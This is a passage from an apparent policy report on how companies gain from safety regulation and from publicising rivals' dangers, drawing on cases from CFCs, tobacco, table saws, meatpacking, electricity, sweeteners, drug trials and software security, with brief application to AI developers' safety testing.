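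A developer may also publicise a shared harm because it wants regulation. Amodei's admission that Anthropic had had incidents similar to OpenAI's might put customers off both companies, but a danger common to every developer is a much better argument for regulating the whole industry than one company's mistake. A developer that wants less pressure to race, or expects regulation to burden its competitors more, can gain from admitting the harm even if it loses some sales.

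Competition is least likely to expose harms that every product shares, that nobody can fix cheaply and that no company wants a rule about. People with nothing to sell have to find these harms, which costs money. Beales and colleagues observe that information is expensive to produce but cheap to pass on, so whoever pays for it collects only part of its value. A university laboratory that discovered the leaks would help every customer of both companies but might not be paid by any of them.

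### Funding methods that suit the sponsor

Companies can also influence what other researchers find without corrupting anyone. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing these irregularities might prevent fatal heart attacks, but warned that the drugs could also endanger patients. His group judged a drug by whether patients survived, which took years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, measured whether a drug made the heartbeat more regular, which took days or weeks.

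Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker measure. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such drugs, where one speaker said measuring deaths was unreasonably expensive. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. The researchers they still funded published more, wrote textbooks and advised the regulator. In 1989, a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By then, doctors had prescribed them so widely that the drugs may have killed tens of thousands of people or more.

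Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with the companies. Many industry-funded researchers also took leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger. The companies had merely given more resources to honest people whose methods already suited the companies' interests.

Holman and Bruner used a computer simulation so they could rule out any effect of money on the researchers' judgement. Twenty simulated researchers choose between a drug that works 45% of the time and no treatment, which works 50% of the time. Their methods differ, so some overestimate the drug. They share results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. When someone leaves, a newcomer adopts an existing researcher's methods, most likely those of a productive one. The drug's maker pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods favour the drug.

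The company's funding never directly changed a researcher's beliefs or methods, but it made the group less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts strengthened this effect. The funding had no such effect when all the researchers started with equally accurate methods. Public funding for the most productive researchers made the problem worse, because the company's money had helped some of them become productive. Public funding helped when the funder ignored trials that the company had paid for.

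The simulation shows that honest researchers can reach a biased consensus, but not how often they do. AI safety researchers face the same choice between quick and slow measures. They can spend an afternoon counting how many dangerous requests a model refuses, but it might take years to learn whether the model's users do more harm than they would without it. Competing developers might each fund the methods that favour their own model, which would preserve some variety in methods. But if all their models cause the same harm, they would all tend to prefer methods that make it look small.

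### When a disclosure rule reduces testing

Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, finds that requiring companies to publish every test they run to prevent selective publication can backfire, because it changes how much research they do. In his model, a company has to do more research when readers cannot see how much it has done, and it then discloses everything it found.

Suppose a customer will pay Northgate $60,000 times the pass rate it expects from Northgate's agent on a safety test. Before any testing, the customer thinks every pass rate is equally likely, so it would pay $30,000. Each test costs Northgate $2,800. If the customer can see how many tests Northgate runs, good and bad results cancel out on average, so the expected price stays at $30,000 and Northgate saves money by running none.

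Now suppose that the customer cannot see this, but expects Northgate to have run eight tests and counts any missing result as a failure. If Northgate publishes nothing, the customer assumes that it failed all eight, expects a pass rate of one in ten, and pays $6,000. Running all eight tests costs $22,400 and brings the expected price back to $30,000, which leaves Northgate with $7,600. Northgate does better by running the tests and publishing the results, although it would have kept the full $30,000 if it could have proved that it had run none.

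If a law makes Northgate publish every test, the customer can trust that an empty record means it ran none, so Northgate stops testing. *The Whole Truth?* reaches a similar result for drug companies. When they can suppress bad results, they need more testing to persuade a regulator, but the regulator approves more drugs and their average quality does not fall. Whether the public gains overall from suppression depends on whether the extra approvals are worth the cost of the extra tests.

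These results hold only if readers can work out how much testing a company would find worthwhile. If the danger is unfamiliar, or the developer's costs and abilities are secret, readers may not know whether to expect eight tests or none. A company can then hide a bad result, as Calder did with its score of 10. Henry also identifies cases in which the company withholds evidence, and a disclosure law looks more attractive in those cases. Legislators can avoid the loss of testing by requiring specific tests as well as publication, but those requirements will not cover dangers they have not thought to include.

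## How have firms in other industries gained from safety rules?

Economic models show that a firm can profit from a safety rule that hurts its competitors, but not how often such rules are also worth having. Four American cases, from the refrigerant, cigarette, power-tool and meatpacking industries, give some idea. These cases are well known partly because critics suspected the firms' motives, so they do not show how common this conduct is.

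### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam because the gases were cheap and not poisonous. By the mid-1970s the American company DuPont had more than half of US capacity to make them and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy much of the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation.

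*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont resisted regulation for most of the next twelve years. The company helped pay for academic research and asked the government to wait two or three years for the results. It warned that businesses connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. But it also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

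American consumer companies began to abandon CFC spray cans in 1975, and the US government then restricted them. European governments rejected this approach, so European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans while American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. The American producers now had excess capacity, and for over a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. DuPont's scientists had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while they could still buy CFCs. In the early 1980s new studies predicted less ozone loss and regulation looked less likely, so DuPont stopped funding the search for substitutes.

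British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The next year two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. One of them also thought that strict US regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported international limits.

DuPont expected better profits from the substitutes than from CFCs. It thought they would sell for five to ten times as much, and making them required difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep most competitors out. At five times the old price, DuPont could double its revenue while selling only 40% as much. Customers would hardly notice the increase. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, even a tenfold price rise would add only $18 to its cost. But the substitutes had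 no market until governments restricted CFCs, and DuPont had already seen what happened when only the American government restricted them.

In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000. DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, but it accepted the treaty partly because the likely alternative was a faster phase-out in the United States alone.

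Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's commercial interests, the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of US regulation all shaped the treaty. DuPont gives more credit to the science, and in 2007 testimony it described itself as "responding to the rapid advances in the science". It is hard to choose between these explanations for 1986, because the science, the threat of regulation and the prospect of profit all favored the same decision.

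*Du Pont*, a critical report by Greenpeace, quotes a letter that DuPont's chairman sent to US senators on 4 March 1988. He wrote that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month an international panel reported that ozone was already disappearing over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its factories and commercial prospects had barely changed since the letter, so the new evidence probably determined the timing. But the decision was much easier because DuPont had been preparing to sell substitutes since 1986.

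Fear of lawsuits may also have influenced DuPont. The company had publicly promised to stop if the evidence became credible, and one of its own scientists had sat on the panel, so it could hardly have claimed in court that it had not known.

DuPont's later behaviour fits the commercial explanation better. In January 1990, according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation, DuPont testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". In 1991 it urged the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to speed up the phase-out, and President George H. W. Bush moved the deadline to the end of 1995. New measurements over the Arctic had strengthened the scientific case in the meantime, but DuPont had also come closer to having a substitute to sell.

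Large chemical companies gained from the treaty, and small producers, especially in developing countries, lost because they could not make the substitutes. Developing countries wanted guaranteed access to the technology. Governments set up a fund to help them but refused to make licensing compulsory, which protected DuPont and the other companies that owned the technology.

Even so, DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies, which had been among its most profitable CFC customers, switched to water-based cleaning without waiting for DuPont's substitute. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers could make as CFCs became scarce. It also restricted hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a group of substitutes that still damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did. DuPont's other main substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments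 are now phasing them out too. By 2018 Chemours, which DuPont had spun off, was selling a replacement for HFCs. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours had asked the EPA to help secure a "level playing field" against much smaller competitors that sold natural refrigerants.

The public benefit was large. In a teaching case, the business school INSEAD (2026) credits DuPont's 1988 decision with speeding up the industry's transformation and helping to heal the ozone layer, a recovery scientists documented thirty years later.

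### Philip Morris and the Tobacco Control Act

In June 2009 President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate how companies make and market tobacco products. He described it as a step in a long fight against the tobacco companies. A spokesman for Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, told The Washington Times (2009) that Altria had supported the bill. Philip Morris had about half of the American cigarette market. R.J. Reynolds, whose parent company had about 28%, opposed the bill.

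Philip Morris had been preparing for regulation for at least ten years. In 1999 tobacco companies were still arguing in court that the FDA had no authority over them. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*, a study of documents that lawsuits made public, describes an internal Philip Morris presentation from that year that recommended working with regulators to settle open scientific questions, such as how to measure whether a new product was less harmful.

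Philip Morris gave other reasons in public. It argued in Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures* that the industry lacked national manufacturing standards and that counterfeit cigarettes hurt honest sellers. Both complaints were reasonable, but fixing either problem would help Philip Morris most because it was the largest legal seller.

Its competitors thought the bill would protect its lead. Limits on advertising do little harm to Marlboro, which smokers already know, but make it hard to introduce a new brand. One rival, quoted in CSP Daily News, predicted that the law would lock in the leader's market share and create "insurmountable barriers" to less harmful products. Some health experts agreed that it would protect the leader's market share. *Thank You for Regulating*, a law review article, quotes one who suggested renaming an earlier version of the bill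 the "Marlboro Protection Act".

In Alston & Bird's *Marc Scheineson Quoted by Dow Jones* (2009), the lawyer Marc Scheineson describes Philip Morris as gambling that it could survive whatever the FDA did and "some of their weaker competitors cannot". Its parent company, Altria, accounted for $83 million of the $155 million that the tobacco industry had spent on lobbying since 2003, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. Those totals cover lobbying on every subject, so they are a better measure of Altria's influence than of its spending on this law.

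Public health researchers disagreed about whether the law was worth having. *Compromise or Capitulation?* argued that it took away states' power to set stricter product standards, and that it made the FDA consider matters such as "technical achievability", which would give companies grounds to sue over any rule they disliked. Many health groups supported the law anyway. They had opposed weaker bills that Philip Morris backed in 2001, but the 2009 law closed some of their loopholes.

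The warning about lawsuits proved right. The Act required picture warnings covering half the front and back of each cigarette packet. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* recounts that cigarette companies sued, and that an appeals court struck down the FDA's first set in 2012. The FDA issued a second set in 2020, but further lawsuits were still delaying it at the end of 2022.

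The Act did not give Altria the same lead in newer products that it had in cigarettes. Altria's *2025 Annual Report* put its on! nicotine pouches at 8.2% of the US oral tobacco market. The FDA did not approve six products in a newer version of the brand until December 2025, CSP Daily News reported. In the same report, Altria's chief executive complained about the slow "pace of FDA authorizations" and put illegal products at more than 70% of the vape market. The approval process slows Altria down and leaves much of that market to sellers of illegal vapes, who skip the FDA's review and its costs.

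It is hard to tell how much good the Act has done. Smoking was already declining before 2009, so a further decline does not show that the law worked. The FDA's review may have kept dangerous products away from people who obey the law, but it may also have delayed products that would have helped smokers quit.

### SawStop and the table-saw rule

The operator of a table saw pushes wood by hand into a motor-driven blade that sticks up through the table. Around 2000, a group that included Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, developed a system that detects when skin touches the blade and stops it almost at once. The user gets a small cut instead of losing a finger.

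Gass first tried to sell the invention to the big toolmakers. In 2002 Ryobi nearly agreed to pay a royalty of 3% of each saw's wholesale price, rising to 8% if the whole industry adopted the system, according to Hackaday (2017). Ryobi never signed, and Gass's group started making saws under the name SawStop. In April 2003 they petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require table saws to have a system that reduces or prevents blade injuries.

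CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that about 49,000 people needed medical treatment for injuries from table saw blades in 2017, and that about 9% of these injuries were amputations. The Commission put the annual cost of the injuries at $3.97 billion. More than two-thirds of that was the value its economists placed on pain and suffering, based on jury awards.

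The Commission proposed a performance test instead of requiring a particular technology. A saw would pass if its blade cut no more than 3.5 mm into an artificial finger moving towards it at one metre per second. The economists estimated that the proposal would cost $208 million to $401 million a year. Saw buyers would bear most of this cost because the cheapest saws would more than double in price, to at least $400. Sales would fall by 17% to 50%.

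The Commission estimated that the rule would still leave the public $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion better off each year. These figures are somewhat too high because the Commission calculated them as if the device would prevent all the harm, though it assumed elsewhere that the device would prevent only 90%. Correcting this reduces the range to about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

A more serious weakness of the estimate is that injuries may fall anyway as people replace their old saws. Since 2010 a voluntary industry standard has required new saws to have a better blade guard, and a study of injuries in 2017 found that saws without this guard were seven times as likely to injure someone. The Commission doubted that the guard would reduce injuries, because emergency rooms treated about 30,000 blade injuries in both 2010 and 2021, and many users take the guard off. It conceded that if the guards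 do work, the rule's net benefits "would not be strongly negative and could be positive", which is a much weaker case for regulation.

The rule would also have increased the value of SawStop's patents. The Commission correctly left royalties out of the rule's cost to society, because they only transfer money from one party to another, but they would still be a cost to toolmakers or their customers. At the 8% royalty in the Ryobi draft, SawStop would receive $24 for a saw with a wholesale price of $300. If it received that much for each of the roughly 540,000 saws a year in the Commission's low-cost estimate, the total would be about $13 million a year, or around 1% of even the lower estimate of the public benefit.

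But nobody outside the company knew whether SawStop would accept 8% once its competitors had no choice. By 2023 the company belonged to a German firm, TTS. Feldman (2023), a member of the Commission, complained in a letter to TTS and Gass that they had not disclosed any licensing terms. In 2019 a TTS executive had told Commission staff that the firm wanted a licensing strategy that would spread the technology without "unduly harming SawStop's interests". Stuart (2024) reports in *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* that other toolmakers told the Commission SawStop had refused to license to them.

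SawStop had also used its patents to force a similarly safe saw off the US market. The German company Bosch sold a saw with its own safety system, and in the Commission's tests its blade cut 1.8 to 2.5 mm into the artificial finger, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 mm for SawStop's. Bosch's system also left the blade undamaged, so it was cheaper to reset. In January 2017 the US International Trade Commission found that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents and barred imports of its saw. The companies settled in 2018, but Bosch did not bring the saw back.

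In February 2024 SawStop tried to answer the fear of a monopoly with a promise, published in Industry Today, to give up one important patent on the day a rule took effect. Its chief executive told the Commission that the company was "not a gatekeeper". Three months later SawStop sued Felder, an Austrian company whose rival system the Commission had cited as evidence that other manufacturers could comply without SawStop. The *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) notes that SawStop owned more than 100 patents and that the lawsuit involved three it had not offered to give up. The two companies later settled.

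A company that mainly wanted fewer injuries would have had little reason to keep Bosch's saw off the market. SawStop acted much more like a firm trying to keep compliance expensive for its competitors. It did have a legal right to defend its patents, and without them Gass might never have raised the money to build a safer saw.

The Commission withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, and the Federal Register (2025) notice states that any future rule would require a new proposal. Under its new leadership, the CPSC listed the withdrawal among its achievements, saying it had "Prevented a would-be table saw monopoly". In CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule*, a commissioner who supported the rule had objected even to giving manufacturers three years to comply, arguing that another 150,000 people would be badly hurt in that time.

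Buyers can now choose between several safer saws. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* notes that some of SawStop's patents have expired and that the saw makers Felder and Altendorf sell saws with different safety systems. But these are large professional machines. In 2023, Felder's cost more than $25,000, while SawStop's cheapest saw cost $900 and an ordinary one cost as little as $139.

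### The Chicago meatpackers

In the late nineteenth century a few large Chicago companies began sending refrigerated beef across the United States by rail. The beef was cheaper than freshly killed local meat, and many town slaughterhouses lost their customers. Farmers also worried that so few buyers could push down the price of cattle.

Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, argues that these complaints help explain why Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act in 1891, a year after the Sherman Act, the first federal antitrust law. In his account, small firms wanted protection, and the safety rule was partly aimed at the market leaders. The *Meat packing* page on Mises Wiki, a libertarian reference site, quotes his conclusion that there was "no evidence of a major health issue at that time over beef consumption".

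One objection is that Congress also wanted to help exporters. Several European governments had banned American pork in the 1880s because of parasites, and federal inspection helped American sellers return to those markets. A government certificate can benefit a whole industry even if its meat was already safe.

Other historians think that the big packers turned inspection to their advantage. *The Big Meat* (2018) portrays them as innovators in meat safety who fought bills that would hurt them and supported those that would help. In 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* shocked readers by describing filthy packing plants, Congress passed a much stricter law. The public paid for the inspectors, and the largest plants received the most inspection. Smaller firms had to rebuild or reorganise their plants to comply, and some closed. Newman, an economist at the University of Tampa, concludes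 that the two laws led to consolidation and higher prices, which hurt consumers and smaller firms.

Libecap's evidence casts doubt on part of this. Refrigerated beef was already putting local slaughterhouses out of business before 1891, so the industry would probably have consolidated without inspection. Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, which is generally hostile to regulation, though that does not make him wrong.

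Inspection may have prevented enough illness to justify the higher prices. If Libecap is right about the beef, the 1891 law probably did little for consumers' health. The 1906 law had more problems to correct, and the public may have gained from it even if the packers did too.

### Private gain and public benefit

DuPont and SawStop stood to gain in similar ways from the ozone treaty and the table-saw rule, since each would create a market for an expensive product that the company was well placed to supply. But the treaty mainly burdened the activity that did the damage. A tonne of CFCs from a European factory destroyed as much ozone as a tonne from DuPont's, so DuPont's rivals could not have kept their old business without causing that harm. SawStop's patents, by contrast, imposed costs on Bosch even though Bosch's saw passed the safety test. The limits on cigarette advertising had both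 kinds of effect, making it harder for any brand to attract new smokers and for a new company to compete with Marlboro.

The profit a company expected from a safety rule was a poor guide to what it eventually received, and an even less reliable guide to what the public received. DuPont did not foresee that some of its best customers would stop needing its products, and SawStop spent more than twenty years asking for a rule it never got.

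Governments can sometimes keep a useful safety rule while reducing the private gain from it. Congress did this when it taxed the windfall from CFCs and restricted substitutes that still damaged the ozone layer. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had fewer options because the law did not let it license patents or control prices. It could require safer saws and leave SawStop to negotiate royalties with its competitors, or drop the rule and leave buyers of cheap saws with the same risk of injury. A legislature able to cap royalties would not have faced that choice.

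## How have firms in other industries used safety findings against rivals?

A company can also hurt a competitor without any new law, by publishing evidence that the competitor's product is dangerous. Firms selling electricity, sugar, cigarettes, drugs and software have all done so. They rarely needed to invent data, and some of the dangers were real, but buyers still often misjudged which product was safer.

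### Edison and alternating current

In 1882 Thomas Edison opened an electric utility in New York that supplied direct current (DC), which flows in one direction, at about 110 volts. At that voltage, the copper wire needed to send power more than a mile or so cost too much. In 1886 George Westinghouse began selling alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second. Transformers can raise AC's voltage so that it can be sent cheaply over longer distances, then lower it before it enters a building. Westinghouse's street wires carried about 1,000 volts.

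Overhead wires killed several people in New York in the spring of 1888. In June, Harold Brown, a largely self-taught electrical engineer, wrote to the *New York Evening Post* to blame AC. He wanted the authorities to limit it to 300 volts, which would have removed most of Westinghouse's cost advantage.

The next month Brown gave a demonstration at Columbia College, where he forced a 76-pound Newfoundland mix into a wooden cage in front of the audience (Kean, 2021, *The Cruel Animal Testing Behind Thomas Edison's Quest to Show the Dangers*). He gave the dog DC shocks of up to 1,000 volts, which it survived, and then killed it with 330 volts of AC. The comparison was worthless because the DC had already injured the dog. Brown answered that objection a few days later by killing three more dogs with AC alone.

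Edison had been making the same case. A dentist who wanted New York to execute criminals by electricity had asked for his advice. Smithsonian Magazine's *Edison vs. Westinghouse* reports that Edison, though he opposed the death penalty, eventually replied that the most effective machines were "alternating machines", made mainly by Westinghouse. In December 1888 his laboratory hosted a test for a committee advising New York on the method. Scientific American's *The Westinghouse/Edison Rivalry* reports that AC killed several calves and a horse, and that the committee was impressed even though the animals did not die quickly.

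New York chose AC for its electric chair and hired Brown to build it. Westinghouse refused to sell the state any generators, so Brown obtained some by other means. Brown had presented himself as an independent expert, but Edison was secretly paying him. In August 1889 a newspaper printed letters stolen from Brown's office that showed how closely he had worked with Westinghouse's competitors. A year later New York executed William Kemmler. He was still breathing after the first shock, so the executioners gave him a second.

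Some of the best-known stories about this campaign are exaggerated or wrong. Someone proposed saying that a criminal had been "westinghoused", but American Heritage notes that the word did not catch on. Many accounts also include the electrocution of Topsy, a circus elephant, at Coney Island. That happened in 1903, more than ten years after AC had won the contest and Edison had left the electric power business. A film company bearing his name recorded it, but there is no good evidence that he had any part in the decision.

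Brown was right that AC is more dangerous than DC at the same voltage. At the frequencies power companies use, AC can stop the heart from beating properly at roughly a quarter to a third of the current needed with DC, and it can also clench a victim's muscles so that he cannot let go of the wire. But transformers lowered AC from its high street voltage to about the level of Edison's supply before it entered homes. High-voltage wires for arc lamps were also killing people in the street, and some of those wires carried DC.

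Someone choosing between AC and DC needed to know how many people each killed for the amount of light it supplied, but Brown did not try to find out. In a circular of December 1888, he called AC the "executioner's current" and asked readers to report any deaths or injuries from electric lighting near them. This could only produce a list of accidents, with no count of the lamps that had harmed nobody. Better insulation and buried cables would also have reduced the deaths, while allowing Westinghouse to stay in business.

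### Sugar and cyclamate

Cyclamate is a calorie-free artificial sweetener, thirty to forty times as sweet as sugar, that American companies put in diet drinks and canned fruit in the 1960s. According to the blog Brooklyn Brainery, it gave the same sweetness as sugar for a tenth of the cost. The blog quotes John Hickson, research director of the sugar industry's foundation, who told *The New York Times* that anyone facing a competitor that cheap had "better find some brickbat you can throw at him".

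The foundation paid scientists to look for harm from cyclamate. One study it supported reported in 1965 that rats given very large doses grew poorly. The blog puts the industry's spending at about $500,000 and credits the industry with discovering that cyclamate caused bladder cancer in rats. But the blog dates the spending to the 1970s, and the government had already banned cyclamate in October 1969.

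The study behind the ban came from Abbott Laboratories, which made cyclamate. ACSH, an advocacy group that has taken industry money and often disputes warnings about chemicals, reports that eight of 240 rats developed bladder tumours after eating a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin in amounts equivalent to a person drinking 350 cans of diet soda a day. Days earlier, an FDA scientist had appeared on television with deformed chicks whose eggs she had injected with cyclamate. A 1958 law barred any food additive that caused cancer in animals at any dose, so officials had little room to consider whether such a high dose was relevant to people.

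Sugar producers gained less from the ban than they might have hoped. Drinks manufacturers switched to saccharin, according to an EBSCO encyclopedia entry. Abbott's rats had eaten a mixture of saccharin and the banned sweetener, so the study could not show which one had caused the tumours. In 1977 the FDA tried to restrict saccharin too, again because of cancer in rats, but Congress stopped it after a public outcry.

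Later reviews largely cleared cyclamate. An FDA committee concluded in 1984 that it did not cause cancer. The National Academy of Sciences agreed the next year that the evidence did not show that cyclamate itself caused cancer, though it wanted more research on whether cyclamate could strengthen the effect of carcinogens. Other scientists fed it to monkeys for up to 24 years and found no clear evidence that it caused cancer. The European Union allows cyclamate, but the United States still does not.

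The sugar foundation was much less persistent when its own product was under suspicion. Cristin Kearns of the University of California, San Francisco, studied the foundation's internal documents and found that it paid for a rat experiment in the late 1960s, then stopped the funding after the experiment found a possible link between sugar and bladder cancer, the disease that ended cyclamate's sales. The industry has since said that the project was late and over budget. The result was preliminary and does not show that sugar causes cancer, but the foundation would have paid for more research after an early warning about cyclamate.

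Hickson's remark is unusually clear evidence of motive, and it has probably led people to give the sugar industry too much credit for the ban. The finding that led to the ban came from Abbott, the company with the most to lose from it. Abbott had every reason to design its test fairly, but the results were still misleading about the effects on people.

### Cigarettes and tar

For decades before scientists linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies advertised that their brands caused less throat irritation or coughing than others. When the first strong studies of the link appeared in the early 1950s, several companies introduced filters and advertised them as protection. Kent, whose filter contained asbestos until 1956, claimed to offer more protection than any other cigarette in history.

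The economist John Calfee, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued in the 1980s that these advertisements helped smokers. A company that promises a less harmful cigarette has to remind its customers that cigarettes are harmful. Competitors then have to respond with filters or lower tar, the sticky smoke residue that contains many of the carcinogens. Each company gained by frightening its rivals' customers, but the combined effect of the advertisements was to make people afraid of smoking itself, and cigarette sales fell in 1953 and 1954.

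Competitors usually keep quiet about a danger their products share. Cigarette companies were the main exception. They could raise the danger because each could point to something in its own cigarette that looked like a remedy.

The cigarette companies found a way to stop hurting one another. In December 1953 the heads of most of the large firms met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations agency, Hill & Knowlton. In January they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it they said the link with cancer was unproven and announced a joint research committee. The companies kept competing for customers, but they now gave the same answer on whether smoking killed people. For the next four decades the public had to rely mainly on doctors and academics for the truth about the risk.

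The FTC also restricted the advertisements, telling companies in 1955 not to make claims about health or low tar without good scientific evidence. The claims returned in 1957, when magazines published independent measurements of tar and the companies rushed to lower theirs. Average tar fell sharply. In 1960 the FTC persuaded the companies to drop tar claims, and it did not reverse this policy until 1966. Calfee thought the regulators had mistaken useful warnings for false reassurance and protected the industry from the only advertising that hurt it.

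His critics reply that the tar numbers misled smokers. Laboratories measured tar with a machine that took puffs of a fixed size. Companies put tiny holes in the filter to let in air and dilute the smoke, but smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, drew harder, or smoked more. The average machine-measured tar per cigarette fell from about 38 mg in the mid-1950s to about 12 mg by the 1990s, but in 2001 the National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that changes in cigarette design had done much to reduce disease. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had known low-tar cigarettes were no safer and had sold them to people who might otherwise have quit.

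Both sides may be right about different decades. A study that followed more than 900,000 Americans, published in 2004, found more lung cancer among people who smoked unfiltered high-tar cigarettes than among those who smoked medium-tar filtered ones, but no difference between medium, low and very low tar. The first reductions, which competition in the 1950s helped to bring about, may therefore have done some good. Later ones mostly lowered the tar measured by smoking machines. Nobody buying cigarettes in 1975 could have told from an advertisement which kind of reduction they were getting, because a drop from 14 mg to 7 mg looks as good as a drop from 38 mg to 19 mg.

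### Antipsychotic drugs

In the 1990s several drug companies introduced new schizophrenia medicines and paid for trials that compared them directly. For *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues took the summaries of 30 such trials, replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B", and removed the doses. Two doctors who did not know who had paid for each trial then judged which drug each summary favoured.

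The sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30 trials. If each drug had been equally likely to win, the sponsor's drug would have won at least 27 about once in 240,000 attempts. The trials also contradicted each other. All five of Eli Lilly's trials comparing its drug olanzapine with risperidone favoured olanzapine. Janssen, which made risperidone, paid for four trials comparing the same two drugs, and three favoured risperidone.

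Companies can get results like these without falsifying anything. Suppose two drugs are equally good. Of every 100 patients, the right dose of either drug helps 60 and gives 10 tremors. A low dose helps only 45, and a high dose still helps 60 but gives 30 tremors. The first company tests the right dose of its drug against a low dose of the other, and reports that its drug helps more people. The second company tests the right dose of its drug against a high dose of the first, and reports that its drug causes fewer tremors.

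Heres and colleagues found real trials with this pattern. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses increased movement problems without helping patients further. Some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, though 20 mg was the most effective dose. How quickly doctors raise the dose also matters. Patients can take a full dose of olanzapine from the first day but have to start risperidone slowly, so a short trial may end before risperidone has had time to work.

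The choice of patients can also favour one drug. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some newer drugs first competed with it. Unless a trial excludes people who have already taken risperidone without benefit, it tests the drug partly on patients for whom it is known not to work. Researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded such people.

Companies can also choose how a trial defines success. Some trials aimed to show only that a new drug was about as good as an older one. The researchers criticised one threshold that would have accepted a drug with just over 60% of the older drug's effect. Other trials compared the drugs on many mental tests. If two equally good drugs are compared on 20 independent tests, with the usual 5% threshold for a significant difference, there is about a 40% chance that the sponsor's drug will do significantly better on at least one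 by luck. The company can then emphasise that test in its report. Publicly registering a trial's methods in advance would prevent some of this.

The researchers admitted they could not prove that any of these choices had changed a result, and they called most of the biases subtle. Companies may also have paid mainly for trials they had good reason to expect to win, or left the losing ones unpublished. Other evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*, a 2008 review, found that differences between the new drugs favoured the funder's product in five of six industry-funded cases. *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs biased?*, a 2024 analysis, found that sponsors' drugs had no advantage on average in how many patients left a trial early for any reason. Sponsors have less freedom in how they count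 those patients than in what they emphasise in a summary.

The rival trials were more useful together than separately. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone did, and risperidone more than quetiapine. Checks for sponsorship and dose changed these results little. As theory predicts, the companies' opposing interests had helped produce evidence on both sides, but doctors waited years for someone to combine it. The ranking covers only symptoms, and olanzapine causes more weight gain than most of its competitors, so it is not the best choice for everyone.

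### Google's Project Zero

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for security flaws in widely used software, including its competitors' software. The team privately tells the maker about a flaw and gives it 90 days to release a fix. After that, the team publishes the technical details whether or not a fix exists.

For more than ten years, Google's researchers let software makers decide when to publish flaws, and many fixes took over six months or never came. Project Zero set the deadline for this reason (Project Zero, 2019). By July 2025, the team had reported 2,131 flaws under the deadline and published 95 of them before users could get a fix.

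In January 2015, Google published a flaw in a Microsoft product two days before the scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. In Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), a senior director wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". He argued that customers mostly cannot protect themselves until the maker sends an update, and that criminals almost never exploit a privately reported flaw before then. A month later, MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported that Google had responded by allowing makers up to 14 extra days if they had already scheduled a fix.

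The two companies disagreed mainly about how often attackers find the same flaw independently. Keeping a flaw quiet protects users if attackers rarely find it themselves, but if they often do, users are already in danger and silence mostly spares the maker embarrassment. Project Zero says it happens often enough to matter. It also argues that one published flaw is usually only part of what an attacker needs, and that anyone able to build the rest could probably have found another way in.

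Schoen (2022), a member of the team, reported that makers' average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021. Among the companies that received the most reports, his figures show that Google fixed flaws much faster than its two main competitors.

| Maker | Flaws fixed, 2019–2021 | Fixed within 90 days | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
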